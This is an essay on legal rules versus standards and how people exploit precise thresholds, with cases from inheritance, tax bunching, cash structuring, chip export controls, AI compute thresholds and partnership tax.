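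The Dutch legal theorist Jaap Hage developed a logic in which rules and principles both supply reasons. When a rule applies, it normally also excludes the principles behind it, on the ground that the lawmaker has already weighed them. A norm can exclude many other reasons or only a few, so the model allows for norms between rules and principles. The University of Groningen paper *Rules and principles (revisited)* also places typical rules and typical principles at two extremes, with many hybrids between them.

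### What a gamer has to defeat

A rule with several conditions can be thought of as a product of ones and zeros. If any condition is not met, it counts as zero, so the product is zero and the rule does not apply. Suppose a legislature bars anyone convicted of murder from inheriting under the victim's will. A killer who bargained the charge down to manslaughter would still get the property. So would a killer whose wife inherited it from the victim and then left it to him.

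The principle in *Riggs* is harder to escape. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) summarises a case in which the victim's property would have reached the husband through his wife's estate. In the official decision, New York Courts' *Matter of Edwards*, the judges traced the principle to *Riggs* and refused to let him inherit indirectly, without needing an amendment to cover inheritance through a spouse.

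Alexy designed his formula for constitutional rights, but it also helps explain the difference between rules and principles. None of its scores can be zero, so a principle that bears on a case always carries some weight. People can usually keep a principle out of a case only by avoiding the conduct it concerns. Elmer claimed at his trial that the poisoning was an accident. Had that been true, he would not have been profiting from a murder or gaming the law of wills.

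A principle can still lose to opposing arguments, and because it has no fixed wording, lawyers can dispute what it covers. Waldron asks whether the principle in *Riggs* is about crime, fraud or wickedness in general. Legislatures that tried to write it into statutes had to decide whether it should apply to a woman convicted of a lesser homicide after domestic violence, and whether she should lose her share of the matrimonial property as well as any gift in the will. A lawyer for a less sympathetic killer can use the same uncertainty to argue for a narrow version of the principle.

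The lawyer can also look for principles on the other side. Waldron thinks advocates construct such principles almost whenever they need them, because the law, made by political opponents over many generations, contains material for conflicting positions. Judges have no agreed way to measure how much weight these principles carry. Waldron is sceptical of appeals to intuition, which he thinks give each side whatever answer it wants.

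Under the rule about convicted murderers, an adviser looks for the condition that is easiest to avoid and can often tell beforehand whether the plan will work. Under the principle, changing one fact may reduce the weight against the client, but the adviser still has to persuade a judge afterwards that the remaining weight is too small. That makes a scheme riskier, and much the same is true where an anti-abuse standard lets a court override a tax rule. The protection depends on how well the judge resists clever arguments, and the uncertainty also affects honest heirs.

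## Why people go as close to a precise line as they can

In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that anyone who wants to know the law "and nothing else" must look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the consequences it lets him predict. An adviser who searches a statute for the condition that is easiest to avoid is reading it this way. Holmes didn't want lawyers to behave like the bad man. He thought the law's moral vocabulary led them to confuse legal questions with moral ones, and that the bad man's view would help them separate the two. But a person who thinks only about penalties will also tend to go as far as he can without incurring one.

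As a judge, Holmes held that people may lawfully stop just short of a legal line. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916), George Bullen's heirs argued that Wisconsin could not charge inheritance tax on nearly a million dollars' worth of securities. Bullen, a Wisconsin resident, had put them in trust for his family with a Chicago company, but he could cancel the trust at any time and took all the income until he died. Holmes wrote that when the law draws a line, a person on the safe side is "none the worse legally" for using everything the law permits. In *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex Rel. Knox* (1930), he added that a legal line by its nature lets people deliberately go as close to it as they can without crossing it.

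The taxpayers lost both cases. Holmes agreed with the Wisconsin court that a man who can take property back at any time still owns it for tax purposes, so Bullen's fund passed to his family only when he died. Superior Oil had sold petrol in Mississippi to shrimp packers, who took it by boat to fishermen in Louisiana. Under the sale papers, the company owned the petrol until it reached Louisiana, which would have made the sale interstate commerce and exempt from Mississippi's tax. But the packers could do as they liked with the petrol once it was on their wharves. The Court held that paperwork with no other effect could not turn a local sale into an interstate one.

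Holmes therefore supports tax planners less than his best-known sentences suggest. He would not hold a person's motive against them, but he wrote in *Bullen* that an act can be an evasion if it crosses the line set by the law's policy, even when it keeps to "the mere letter of the law". People may go right up to the line, but a court may later decide that the policy set a stricter line than the words did.

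### Individualism, altruism and matched arguments

Duncan Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, writes that a rule lets Holmes's bad man "walk the line", committing frauds that the wording happens to miss. Under a standard, he can't be sure what a judge will call fraud, so he may be more open than he would like. For example, a man selling a car with a failing gearbox can keep quiet about it if the law requires him to disclose only accidents and mileage, but he may decide to mention it if the law forbids him to mislead buyers.

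Kennedy lists three familiar replies in favour of rules. First, a standard also discourages desirable conduct. Second, a standard may be a weak deterrent, because a severe but uncertain punishment can deter less than a mild one that is almost certain. Third, a clear rule warns potential victims. Car buyers who know that the law won't help them will have a mechanic check the gearbox, which may prevent more frauds than an unreliable legal remedy would.

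His main thesis is that in private law, which covers matters such as contracts and compensation for injuries, individualists tend to prefer rules and altruists tend to prefer standards. An individualist thinks people may put their own interests first as long as they respect the rules that protect everyone else, and precise rules tell them where their obligations end. An altruist thinks people owe each other some sharing and sacrifice, and standards such as good faith suit this view because how much people owe depends on the circumstances. The individualist therefore sees the silent car seller as using his freedom, while the altruist thinks he has wronged the buyer.

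The history of American contract law supports Kennedy's thesis. Nineteenth-century judges applied rigid rules and recognised few duties between the parties. Their successors loosened the rules, added a duty of good faith, and excused more people who broke contracts through no fault of their own. But Kennedy's own article contains exceptions. A court that wants to protect suspects may prefer a rigid rule that police must recite their rights before questioning them, because it expects police to apply a looser standard in their own favour. Theorists most expected to find rules in commercial sales, yet the drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American states, chose standards such as "reasonableness". They thought these would be more predictable than the technical rules they replaced.

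Another American legal theorist, Pierre Schlag, was more sceptical, and argued in *Rules and Standards* (1985) that the arguments for the two forms come in matched, opposing pairs and that reciting them settles nothing. Much of Kennedy's material fits this description. One argument is that rules let bad people go right up to the line, and the opposing one is that standards scare good people away from it. Kennedy also found one scholar arguing that changing moral views about unmarried mothers called for case-by-case decisions, and two others arguing that moral change made rigid rules essential in deciding how to treat severely disabled newborns. In *A Semiotics of Legal Argument* (1994), Kennedy later catalogued stock legal arguments in such pairs.

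Schlag is right that such pairs cannot settle the choice in the abstract. But both arguments in a pair are claims about how people behave, and their relative strength can vary from one law to another. An honest car seller who responds to a vague fraud law by disclosing a few faults too many loses very little. If a vague law on reckless treatment leads an honest surgeon to turn away risky patients, some of them may die as a result. The same two arguments apply to both laws, but the case for vagueness is much stronger for the car seller.

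### People who look for gaps

Dan Kahan, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the case for vagueness is strong across much of criminal law. *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking* (Kahan, 1997) gives examples of how offenders get round precise prohibitions. If the law forbids forging vehicle titles, they trick a state agency into issuing genuine titles with false information. If it forbids taking forged cheques across state lines, they cross the line first and sign the cheques afterwards. If it bans a hallucinogen by its chemical composition, manufacturers alter the molecule slightly without changing its effects on the user.

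Kahan argued in *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse* (1997) that the more easily people can find out what the law says, the more easily they can find and exploit the gaps between what is immoral and what is illegal. His remedy, which he calls "the prudence of obfuscation", is for legislatures to write offences in broad terms that courts can adapt to new schemes, and for courts usually to refuse to excuse people who misjudge what those terms cover.

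Kahan uses this to explain the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He thinks the law punishes even reasonable mistakes in order to make legal research less valuable. The usual explanation is that refusing the excuse encourages people to learn the law, but Kahan points out that excusing reasonable mistakes would encourage them more, since careful research would then protect people even when it led them to the wrong answer.

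Kahan's main example is Julio Marrero, a guard at a federal prison in Connecticut, whom police arrested with a pistol at a Manhattan disco. New York exempted officers of "any penal correctional institution" from its licensing law, and three of the six judges who ruled on those words thought the exemption covered him. The state's highest court still refused to let him argue that he had made a reasonable mistake. Yeager (1998), in *Kahan on Mistakes*, notes that Marrero had also broken his employer's gun policy, unlawfully supplied guns to others and tried to draw on the police. Kahan thinks that someone like Marrero who relies on the fine print should bear the risk of misreading it.

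Kahan argues that it can be fair to punish people under a law whose reach they could not have known. People who search for a way around a law usually know that others think their conduct wrong, or they would not be searching. They therefore have fair warning, though no guarantee that the gap will stay open. Kahan quotes a 1952 Supreme Court opinion that similarly held that anyone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line. This is compatible with Holmes's view, which let people approach the line but did not promise to tell them where it was.

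Drug law shows some limits of using vague laws to prevent gaming. Congress supplemented its list of banned drugs with the Analogue Act, which covers unlisted substances that are, among other things, "substantially similar" in chemical structure to listed ones. According to Brisson (2020), overseas chemists still watch which substances the authorities list and alter the molecules to escape both the list and the Act. When Congress passed the Act, most of these drugs came from makeshift American laboratories. Manufacturers in China now produce them in bulk, and a vague law does little to deter people whom prosecutors cannot reach.

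Sellers in the United States do face prosecution. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), a federal appeals court found that the government had overreached at two defendants' trial, partly by keeping out evidence that they had cooperated with law enforcement. Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), lawyers for two other defendants, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that "substantially similar in chemical structure" has no scientific meaning. They were arguing for their clients, but if they are right, a shopkeeper who wanted to obey the law could not find out how by asking a chemist.

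### Torture and moral deliberation

Jeremy Waldron's *Torture and Positive Law* (2004) makes a similar argument about torture, in response to memoranda in which Bush administration lawyers read the American ban on torture narrowly. Waldron denies that anyone has a legitimate interest in knowing exactly how close to torture they may come. A taxpayer who asks how much she can deduct wants to keep her own money, which is a legitimate aim, but an interrogator who asks how long he may keep a prisoner in a freezing cell is already planning to make the prisoner suffer. If the ban's vagueness makes him stop early, he loses nothing he had a right to.

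Waldron objects to officials who ask what the ban covers because they see it as an obstacle to get around. Others may ask the same question for better reasons. A commander, for example, might want to know so that her soldiers stay well away from anything the ban covers.

In *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (2010), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that vague standards are valuable because they can make people think about what they owe each other, where a precise rule would let them simply follow instructions. Suppose a landlord must give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. He complies if he sends a message on Monday morning and lets himself in on Tuesday morning, even if his tenant is asleep after a night shift. If the law instead requires "reasonable" notice, he has to consider this tenant's circumstances, and he may ask when she sleeps. Walter Kirn described a similar effect when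 he recalled driving more attentively under Montana's vague speed law.

Shiffrin's argument works best for people who have some wish to act well and will deal with each other again. The bad man also deliberates under a standard, but he considers what a judge is likely to accept.

### Planning and trust

The first argument for precise lines is that honest people need to be able to rely on the law. Kennedy quotes Montesquieu's remark that Ottoman peasants had little incentive to improve their land because no title was safe from the ruler's whims. Kahan accepts a version of this point for tax, securities and antitrust law. These laws regulate useful activities that would not be wrong if the law did not forbid them, and people spend heavily to find out what is allowed. He thinks courts should not extend such laws to past conduct.

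Elsewhere, Kahan relies on judges to use open norms sensibly. He thinks their experience and immersion in community values give them a "situation sense" of which conduct deserves punishment, and that prosecutors, juries and other judges restrain the few who lack it. In one of his examples, a congressional candidate was convicted for distributing anonymous bumper stickers. The statute plainly covered them, but an appeals court reversed the conviction because federal candidates everywhere, including presidential ones, did the same. The candidate benefited because respectable people shared the practice, and judges would have been less likely to excuse one common only among people they distrust.

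Another of Kahan's cases is stronger evidence against his view. South Carolina's courts stretched a trespass law to convict black people who had refused to leave a segregated lunch counter, and the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions in 1964. Kahan attributes the disagreement to competing regional norms. If he is right, the state judges had the immersion in community values that he relies on, and it led them to punish people for resisting segregation.

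Kahan replies that we can't avoid trusting officials, since a judge willing to abuse a standard could also ignore a rule. This is true, but abuse of a standard is easier to hide. Kennedy notes that everyone can tell whether a judge is applying a clear rule. A judge who misuses a standard can describe the result as a judgement about the facts.

### What the lawmaker wants

How much it matters that people go close to a line depends on what the lawmaker wants, and Kennedy sorts laws on that basis. Some are formalities, such as the requirement that two witnesses sign a will. The lawmaker only wants a reliable record and doesn't mind who inherits, so doing the bare minimum is enough. Other laws put a price on harm. On one view of contract law, a firm may break a contract if it pays compensation, and a firm that works out the cost to the last dollar is behaving as the lawmaker intends. The right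 to plan is strongest for laws like these. It is also strong in tax, where keeping one's own money is a legitimate aim, though lawmakers object when a scheme like Bullen's defeats the purpose of the tax.

The arguments for vagueness fit conduct that the lawmaker wants to eliminate, such as fraud, coercion and cruelty, where going closer to the line often does more harm. They also depend on people agreeing that the conduct is wrong. Yeager, who accepts much of Kahan's argument, objects that far too many cases fall near the boundary between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong only because the law prohibits them. Kahan treats Marrero's pistol as a moral matter partly because New Yorkers feared handguns. In a town where most households own one, carrying the same pistol would be little evidence of his character.

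Open norms are also riskier where the people who apply them have power over a group they distrust, as at the lunch counter. Kennedy's rule for the police is a response to that risk. It is compatible with Waldron's refusal to give interrogators a precise line, because an officer who only just complies with the duty to recite a suspect's rights has still recited them, whereas an interrogator who only just avoids torture has still been cruel. A lawmaker could give interrogators a precise rule set well short of the harm, such as a ban on touching prisoners, so that going right up to the line would do no harm in itself. An interrogator might still turn off the heating, though, so the law would also need its vaguer ban on cruelty.

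## Crowding at legal thresholds and the laws written against it

When a legal threshold is a number and officials record where everyone falls relative to it, economists can count the people who stop just short of it. If a tax rate rises at an income of $20,000, for example, more people than usual will report incomes of almost exactly $20,000, which economists call bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the incomes away from the threshold and use it to estimate how many people would have reported each income near $20,000 without the threshold. They then subtract that estimate from the number of people who reported incomes just on the favourable side.

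The size of the excess depends partly on how much it costs to cross the threshold. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) distinguishes kinks from notches. At a kink, the tax rate rises only on income above the threshold, so earning a dollar too many costs a few extra cents. At a notch, the whole tax bill jumps, so the same dollar may cost hundreds. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) classifies the many tax policies that create notches.

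### Estimating how strongly people respond

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used the excess at a kink to estimate an elasticity: the percentage by which reported income changes when the share people keep of an extra dollar changes by one per cent. Suppose the tax rate rises from t₀ to t₁ at income K, and let r = (1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁). In the restatement by Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, Saez's formula is equivalent to

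B ≈ K(rᵉ − 1) · ½(f₋ + f₊/rᵉ)

Here B is the number of extra people at the kink, e is the elasticity, and f₋ and f₊ are the numbers of people per dollar of income just below and just above the kink. The term K(rᵉ − 1) is the width of the income range from which people moved down to the kink, and the other term estimates how many people per dollar would otherwise have been in that range.

Suppose the rate rises from zero to 20 per cent at $20,000, so that r is 1.25, and that without the kink there would be one person at each dollar of income nearby. If 900 extra people report $20,000, they would otherwise have reported incomes up to $20,900. So rᵉ is 20,900/20,000, or 1.045, and the elasticity is about 0.2.

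Kleven and Waseem developed a method for studying notches, thresholds at which a tax bill jumps, in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), later published as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013). They used about a million Pakistani tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which rose with each bracket. If the rate rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent at 300,000 rupees, a shopkeeper who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000, and one who earns 301,000 keeps only about 278,400. A shopkeeper above the threshold has to earn more than 308,000 to keep more than 285,000.

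People who understood this schedule and could adjust their incomes freely would leave the range between 300,000 and 308,000 empty. In ranges like this, Kleven and Waseem still found 50 to 80 per cent as many self-employed people as they would have expected without the notch, and about 90 per cent as many wage earners. They took these people to be unaware of the notch or unable to respond, and scaled up the excess accordingly. For example, if 80 per cent remain in the range, only one in five has responded, so the excess would be five times as large if everyone did.

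They also give a simple approximation for the elasticity, which comes out somewhat too high:

e ≈ (Δz/z)² ÷ (Δt/(1 − t))

Δz/z is the largest cut in income that people make to reach the threshold, as a fraction of the threshold, t is the tax rate below it, and Δt is the jump in the rate. If people come down to 300,000 rupees from as far as 324,000, Δz/z is 0.08 and the elasticity is about 0.24. With the same elasticity, a kink, where the rate rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent only on income above the threshold, would draw people from less than 2,000 rupees above it, while the notch draws them from as far as 24,000 above.

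Lawmakers can reduce bunching by reducing what people lose when they cross the line, without making the law vaguer. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a schedule that in effect replaced each notch (a jump in the total tax owed) with kinks (jumps in the marginal rate) at higher incomes. Bunching at the old notches disappeared, except perhaps at 500,000 rupees, where people below the line could still avoid filing a return. Few people or none bunched at the new kinks, even though marginal rates rose steeply there.

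### How far to trust the estimates

Incomes may crowd at a tax threshold for reasons other than the tax. Nearly 60 per cent of self-employed Pakistanis reported their incomes in whole thousands, and the tax thresholds were also round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore measured the crowding at similar round numbers where the tax rate did not change, such as 250,000, and subtracted it from the crowding at the thresholds.

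Kinks present a deeper difficulty, because the same excess could come from people who respond strongly or from an unusually large number of people who would have earned about that much anyway. Bertanha and colleagues show this, building on earlier work by Blomquist and Newey. Nobody can observe what the bunchers would have earned without the kink, so any estimate of how strongly they respond depends on an assumption about those earnings. For married, self-employed Americans at a kink in a tax credit for low earners, Saez's assumption gives an elasticity of 0.77, while a weaker assumption shows only that it is at least 0.48.

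Obvious bunching can also occur when people respond only weakly to taxes. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, found that self-employed Norwegians clearly bunched at the start of the top tax bracket, but estimated their average elasticity at no more than 0.161.

People may care about a threshold even when they don't crowd at it. In an earlier draft of his study, Saez (1999) found much less bunching at the first American income tax threshold in 1988, shortly after a reform had moved it, than in 1994. People seem to have needed years to adjust. He also pointed out that people who control their incomes only roughly will form a hump around the threshold instead of a spike.

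Some people may try to stay on the favorable side of a threshold and fail. Pakistan taxed people at the higher, self-employed rates if self-employment brought in at least half their income. Many reported exactly half, so the higher rates applied to them. They may have kept poor records and split their income evenly, or they may have misread the threshold, as the claimants in *Locke* misread their deadline.

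### Real changes and changes on paper

Bunching includes more than gaming, and its different causes may look the same in tax records. A shopkeeper who closes for December to stay under a threshold has really earned less. One who stays open but leaves December's takings off his return has broken the law. A consultant who finishes a job in December but delays the bill until January, so that the income counts towards the next year, comes closest to gaming.

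Researchers can partly separate real changes in income from false reports by comparing self-reported income with income reported by a third party. Saez found that only the self-employed bunched at the first kink of the American tax credit, and that a simple model of tax evasion could explain this bunching. Kleven and Waseem, by contrast, found that bunching among Pakistani wage earners was about two-thirds as large in employer-reported wages as in total taxable income. Since workers cannot easily falsify what their employers report, most of the wage earners' bunching probably reflected real changes in income.

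A tax can also give people a reason to change the figures they report but little reason to change what they do. Pakistani companies pay a minimum tax on turnover when their reported profits are low. At the point where the turnover tax replaces the profit tax, a company gains little by changing how much it produces. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* therefore treats the large cluster of companies at that point as evidence of evasion. It estimates that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income.

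Firms also bunch just below size thresholds. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms between 1995 and 2007, when many labour laws applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer above. Garicano's team estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages could not fall freely, and 1.3 per cent if they could.

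Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, at the French statistics office, found in 2010 that the crowd of firms just below 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in the workforce figures that firms gave the tax authorities. Part of the bunching therefore probably came from how firms counted their workers, which is a reason to doubt estimates that treat the whole crowd as lost growth. The firms didn't necessarily lie, because the two sources counted part-time and temporary staff differently.

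In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied American companies that could put off an expensive audit requirement while outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. Compared with similar companies, those with a reason to stay small invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. They also reported lower earnings and more bad news, which would tend to hold down the share price.

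### Splitting cash deposits

Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the federal government. A person with $30,000 could avoid the report by making four deposits of $7,500, and some courts held that this was lawful. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions in this way. The ban, 31 U.S.C. 5324, forbids people to split transactions for the purpose of evading the report. It therefore protects a fixed threshold with a test of intent, and it sets no lower number that a depositor could stay under. Someone who deposits $12,000 in three equal instalments to avoid the report commits a crime, while a café owner who makes the same deposits because she took $4,000 each day does not.

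Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack and returned with $100,000 in cash. When staff told him they would have to report it, he took the casino's limousine from bank to bank, buying a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring itself was illegal, because the statute punished only "willful" violations. Justice Ginsburg noted that people may split deposits for reasons that aren't sinister, such as a fear that bank reports will attract burglars or a wish to hide wealth from a former spouse.

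Within the year, Congress removed the requirement that prosecutors prove the defendant knew that avoiding the reports this way was a crime. They must still prove that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. The amended law is close to Kahan's view that people who look for a way around a law should bear the risk of being wrong about it.

The ban then caught people who weren't hiding a crime. In 2013 tax agents seized about $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer who said he kept his deposits small because his insurance covered only $10,000 in cash. If that was his reason, he had no forbidden purpose, and the agents had inferred one from the pattern of his deposits. The same year they took almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa and had heard from her mother that smaller deposits saved the bank paperwork. Hinders may well have violated the ban as written,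 since she meant to avoid the reports, but she wasn't concealing a crime. The government eventually returned the money to both of them.

In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money came from lawful sources in about nine-tenths of the structuring seizures it sampled. Civil forfeiture let agents take the money without convicting anyone, so many owners never had a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have had to prove intent. In 2019 Congress limited the tax agency's structuring seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

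The test of purpose closes the loophole better than a lower threshold could, because a depositor cannot escape it by choosing smaller amounts. But the test covers anyone who means to avoid the form, even though the form exists to help the government find crime. The 2019 law brought seizures closer to that aim. It did not change the offence itself, so a person can still commit a crime by structuring money earned honestly.

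The general threshold is still $10,000, although that sum was worth more than $80,000 in today's money when Congress passed the reporting law in 1970. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that members of Congress urged the Treasury's financial crimes office in July to raise the threshold. The office's director said officials might do so, but a related rule proposal did not include an increase.

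The Treasury has lowered the reporting threshold for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges, near the Mexican border. American Banker's *FinCEN tightens rules for transactions near the southern border* describes an order that set the threshold at $200 in 30 postal areas of California and Texas, home to about 1.3 million people. The Treasury raised it to $1,000 in September 2025, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) reports that the current order covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico and runs until 1 March 2027. Someone sending $9,000 would now need at least ten transactions to stay under the threshold, but many more people sending wages home must show identification.

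### Chips designed to the limit

Engineers can design a product to fit a threshold far more exactly than most people can adjust their incomes. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing measure multiplied a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month the company was offering China the A800, which had the same processing power but fell outside the rule because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

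A year later the government dropped the condition on data exchange, which brought both chips under the controls. It also limited processing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368, below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began, and its density was low enough to avoid the others. The rule did not limit how fast a chip could read its own memory, and the H20 was faster at this than the banned H100, which made it useful for running trained AI models.

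It is debatable whether Nvidia was gaming the rule. The company sold these chips openly, and the government had published the limits so that firms would know what they could sell. But in December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a firm redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable Chinese AI, she would control it "the very next day". This was in effect a standard on top of the rule. The government was slow to apply it and did not stop H20 sales until April 2025. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

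Since then, officials' discretion has mattered more than engineering. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In July he told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. By August the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent, though China was also restricting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. This system gives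 companies less reason to reduce a chip's performance and more reason to lobby the officials who grant licences.

Buyers have other ways round a limit on chips, such as buying through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 the government confirmed that sales of advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole.

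Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. A rule of 19 November 2026 treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), it stops Chinese companies from renting large blocks of restricted chips abroad without a licence, and providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one or cut off access. A government can close a loophole and still have trouble with enforcement. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China.

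### Thresholds for training AI

Some AI laws depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model, because more computing generally produces a more capable model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify four techniques that could let a developer build a similarly capable model while staying below a threshold.

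One is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tune it past 10²⁶, and the American order did not make clear whether the second stage counted. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since it usually takes less than one per cent of the original computing and people have published tens of thousands of modified models. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count it only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original computing. They derived this figure from a published relationship between computing and a model's prediction error. Cutting the error by two per cent, the smallest improvement they could distinguish from chance, takes 14.4 per cent more computing (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144).

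They would add up separate rounds of fine-tuning, so a developer couldn't split the work as Ratzlaf split his cash. But the 15 per cent threshold is itself a bright line. In the example, fine-tuning with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, but it wouldn't count because it is only about 13 per cent of the original computing. California's 2025 law on frontier models instead includes later fine-tuning in its 10²⁶ threshold. European guidelines from the same year generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing.

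Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar reuse can reduce the computing needed by up to nine-tenths. They suggest covering the small model whenever the large one was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models built this way. The first proposal works only if regulators know about the larger model, which a developer might never release. Enlarging a trained model by adding untrained parts reduces the computing needed by an estimated 20 to 76 per cent, and the proposed American threshold for such models would fall to 5 × 10²⁵ or even 2 × 10²⁵.

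The remaining technique is to use less computing in training and more each time the model answers a question. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally use 10¹¹ per request, and its developer raises that to 10¹⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos treat the increase as roughly equivalent to 100 times more training, or 10²⁶ operations, which is well over the European threshold. They concede that extra computing on every request is expensive, and that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of smaller models that might qualify.

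All these adjustments depend on estimates of how much computing each technique saves, and engineers keep finding better techniques. Regulators also cannot easily tell who is gaming the threshold, because developers have good commercial reasons to save computing regardless of the law. Bunching methods offer little help because only about 20 known models were above the European threshold at the end of 2024, too few to estimate a smooth distribution.

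The AI Act has some protection against gaming because its compute threshold creates only a presumption, like California's posted speed limits. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has high-impact capabilities, and can change the threshold as technology develops. An early draft of a Californian bill, which the governor later vetoed, went further towards a standard. It would have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Developers could not have escaped that test by training more efficiently, but they would have had to predict a model's capabilities before building it.

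## How closing loopholes makes rules longer in tax and banking

Each proposal for closing the gaps in the compute thresholds would add another figure or exception to the law. American lawmakers have been patching tax rules this way for decades. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach argued that the patching results from using rules instead of standards. He thought that rules have to become more complex than standards when people can rearrange their affairs to suit the law.

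### The mixing bowl

Suppose Ann owns a warehouse that cost her $1 million and is now worth $5 million, and Ben owns a cargo ship with the same cost and value. If they swap, each owes tax on a $4 million gain, as if they had sold for cash. But American law generally doesn't tax people who put property into a partnership, because they still own it in another form. It also generally doesn't tax partners who take property out. So Ann and Ben form a partnership, contribute the warehouse and the ship, and later wind it up, with Ann taking the ship and Ben the warehouse. Through this arrangement, which tax lawyers call a mixing bowl, they have made the same swap but owe no tax until they sell.

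Congress and the Treasury responded with several layers of rules. The regulations presume a sale if a partner contributes property and receives money or other property within two years, and presume no sale if more than two years pass. Clear evidence can rebut either presumption, and there are exceptions for payments such as reasonable returns on a partner's capital. Another provision taxes Ann on her original gain if the partnership gives her warehouse to someone else within seven years. A companion provision taxes her, up to a limit, if she takes out different property in that time. More exceptions cover property that returns to the partner who contributed it and some replacements of similar property. Congress later lengthened the period from five years to seven.

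Ann and Ben can still wait out the seven years if they trust each other, and in the meantime they can give Ann most of the income from the ship. A one-sentence standard could cover them by taxing any use of a partnership that is in substance a swap. Ann and Ben would know that it applied to them, but a shipowner and a warehouse company whose real joint business broke up after three years would be less sure whether it applied to them too.

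### Rare transactions that become common

Weisbach objects to Kaplow's frequency argument because a rule can make rare conduct common, and his explanation builds on that objection. If a rule taxes a rare transaction lightly, advisers will sell that transaction to everyone who can use it, whereas nobody will arrange a freak collision to exploit a gap in negligence law.

The drafter of a tax rule has to cover transactions that people don't yet carry out. Suppose 1,000 transactions are possible in some area and people have ordinary business reasons for only ten of them. A rule has to tax all 1,000 correctly, because people will switch to any that it taxes too lightly. A standard has to settle the treatment of only the ten, because the other 990 stay rare as long as people expect courts to tax them according to their substance. If settling one transaction's treatment in advance costs $20,000,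 the rule costs $20 million. Even if courts spend five times as much on each of the ten, the standard costs $1 million.

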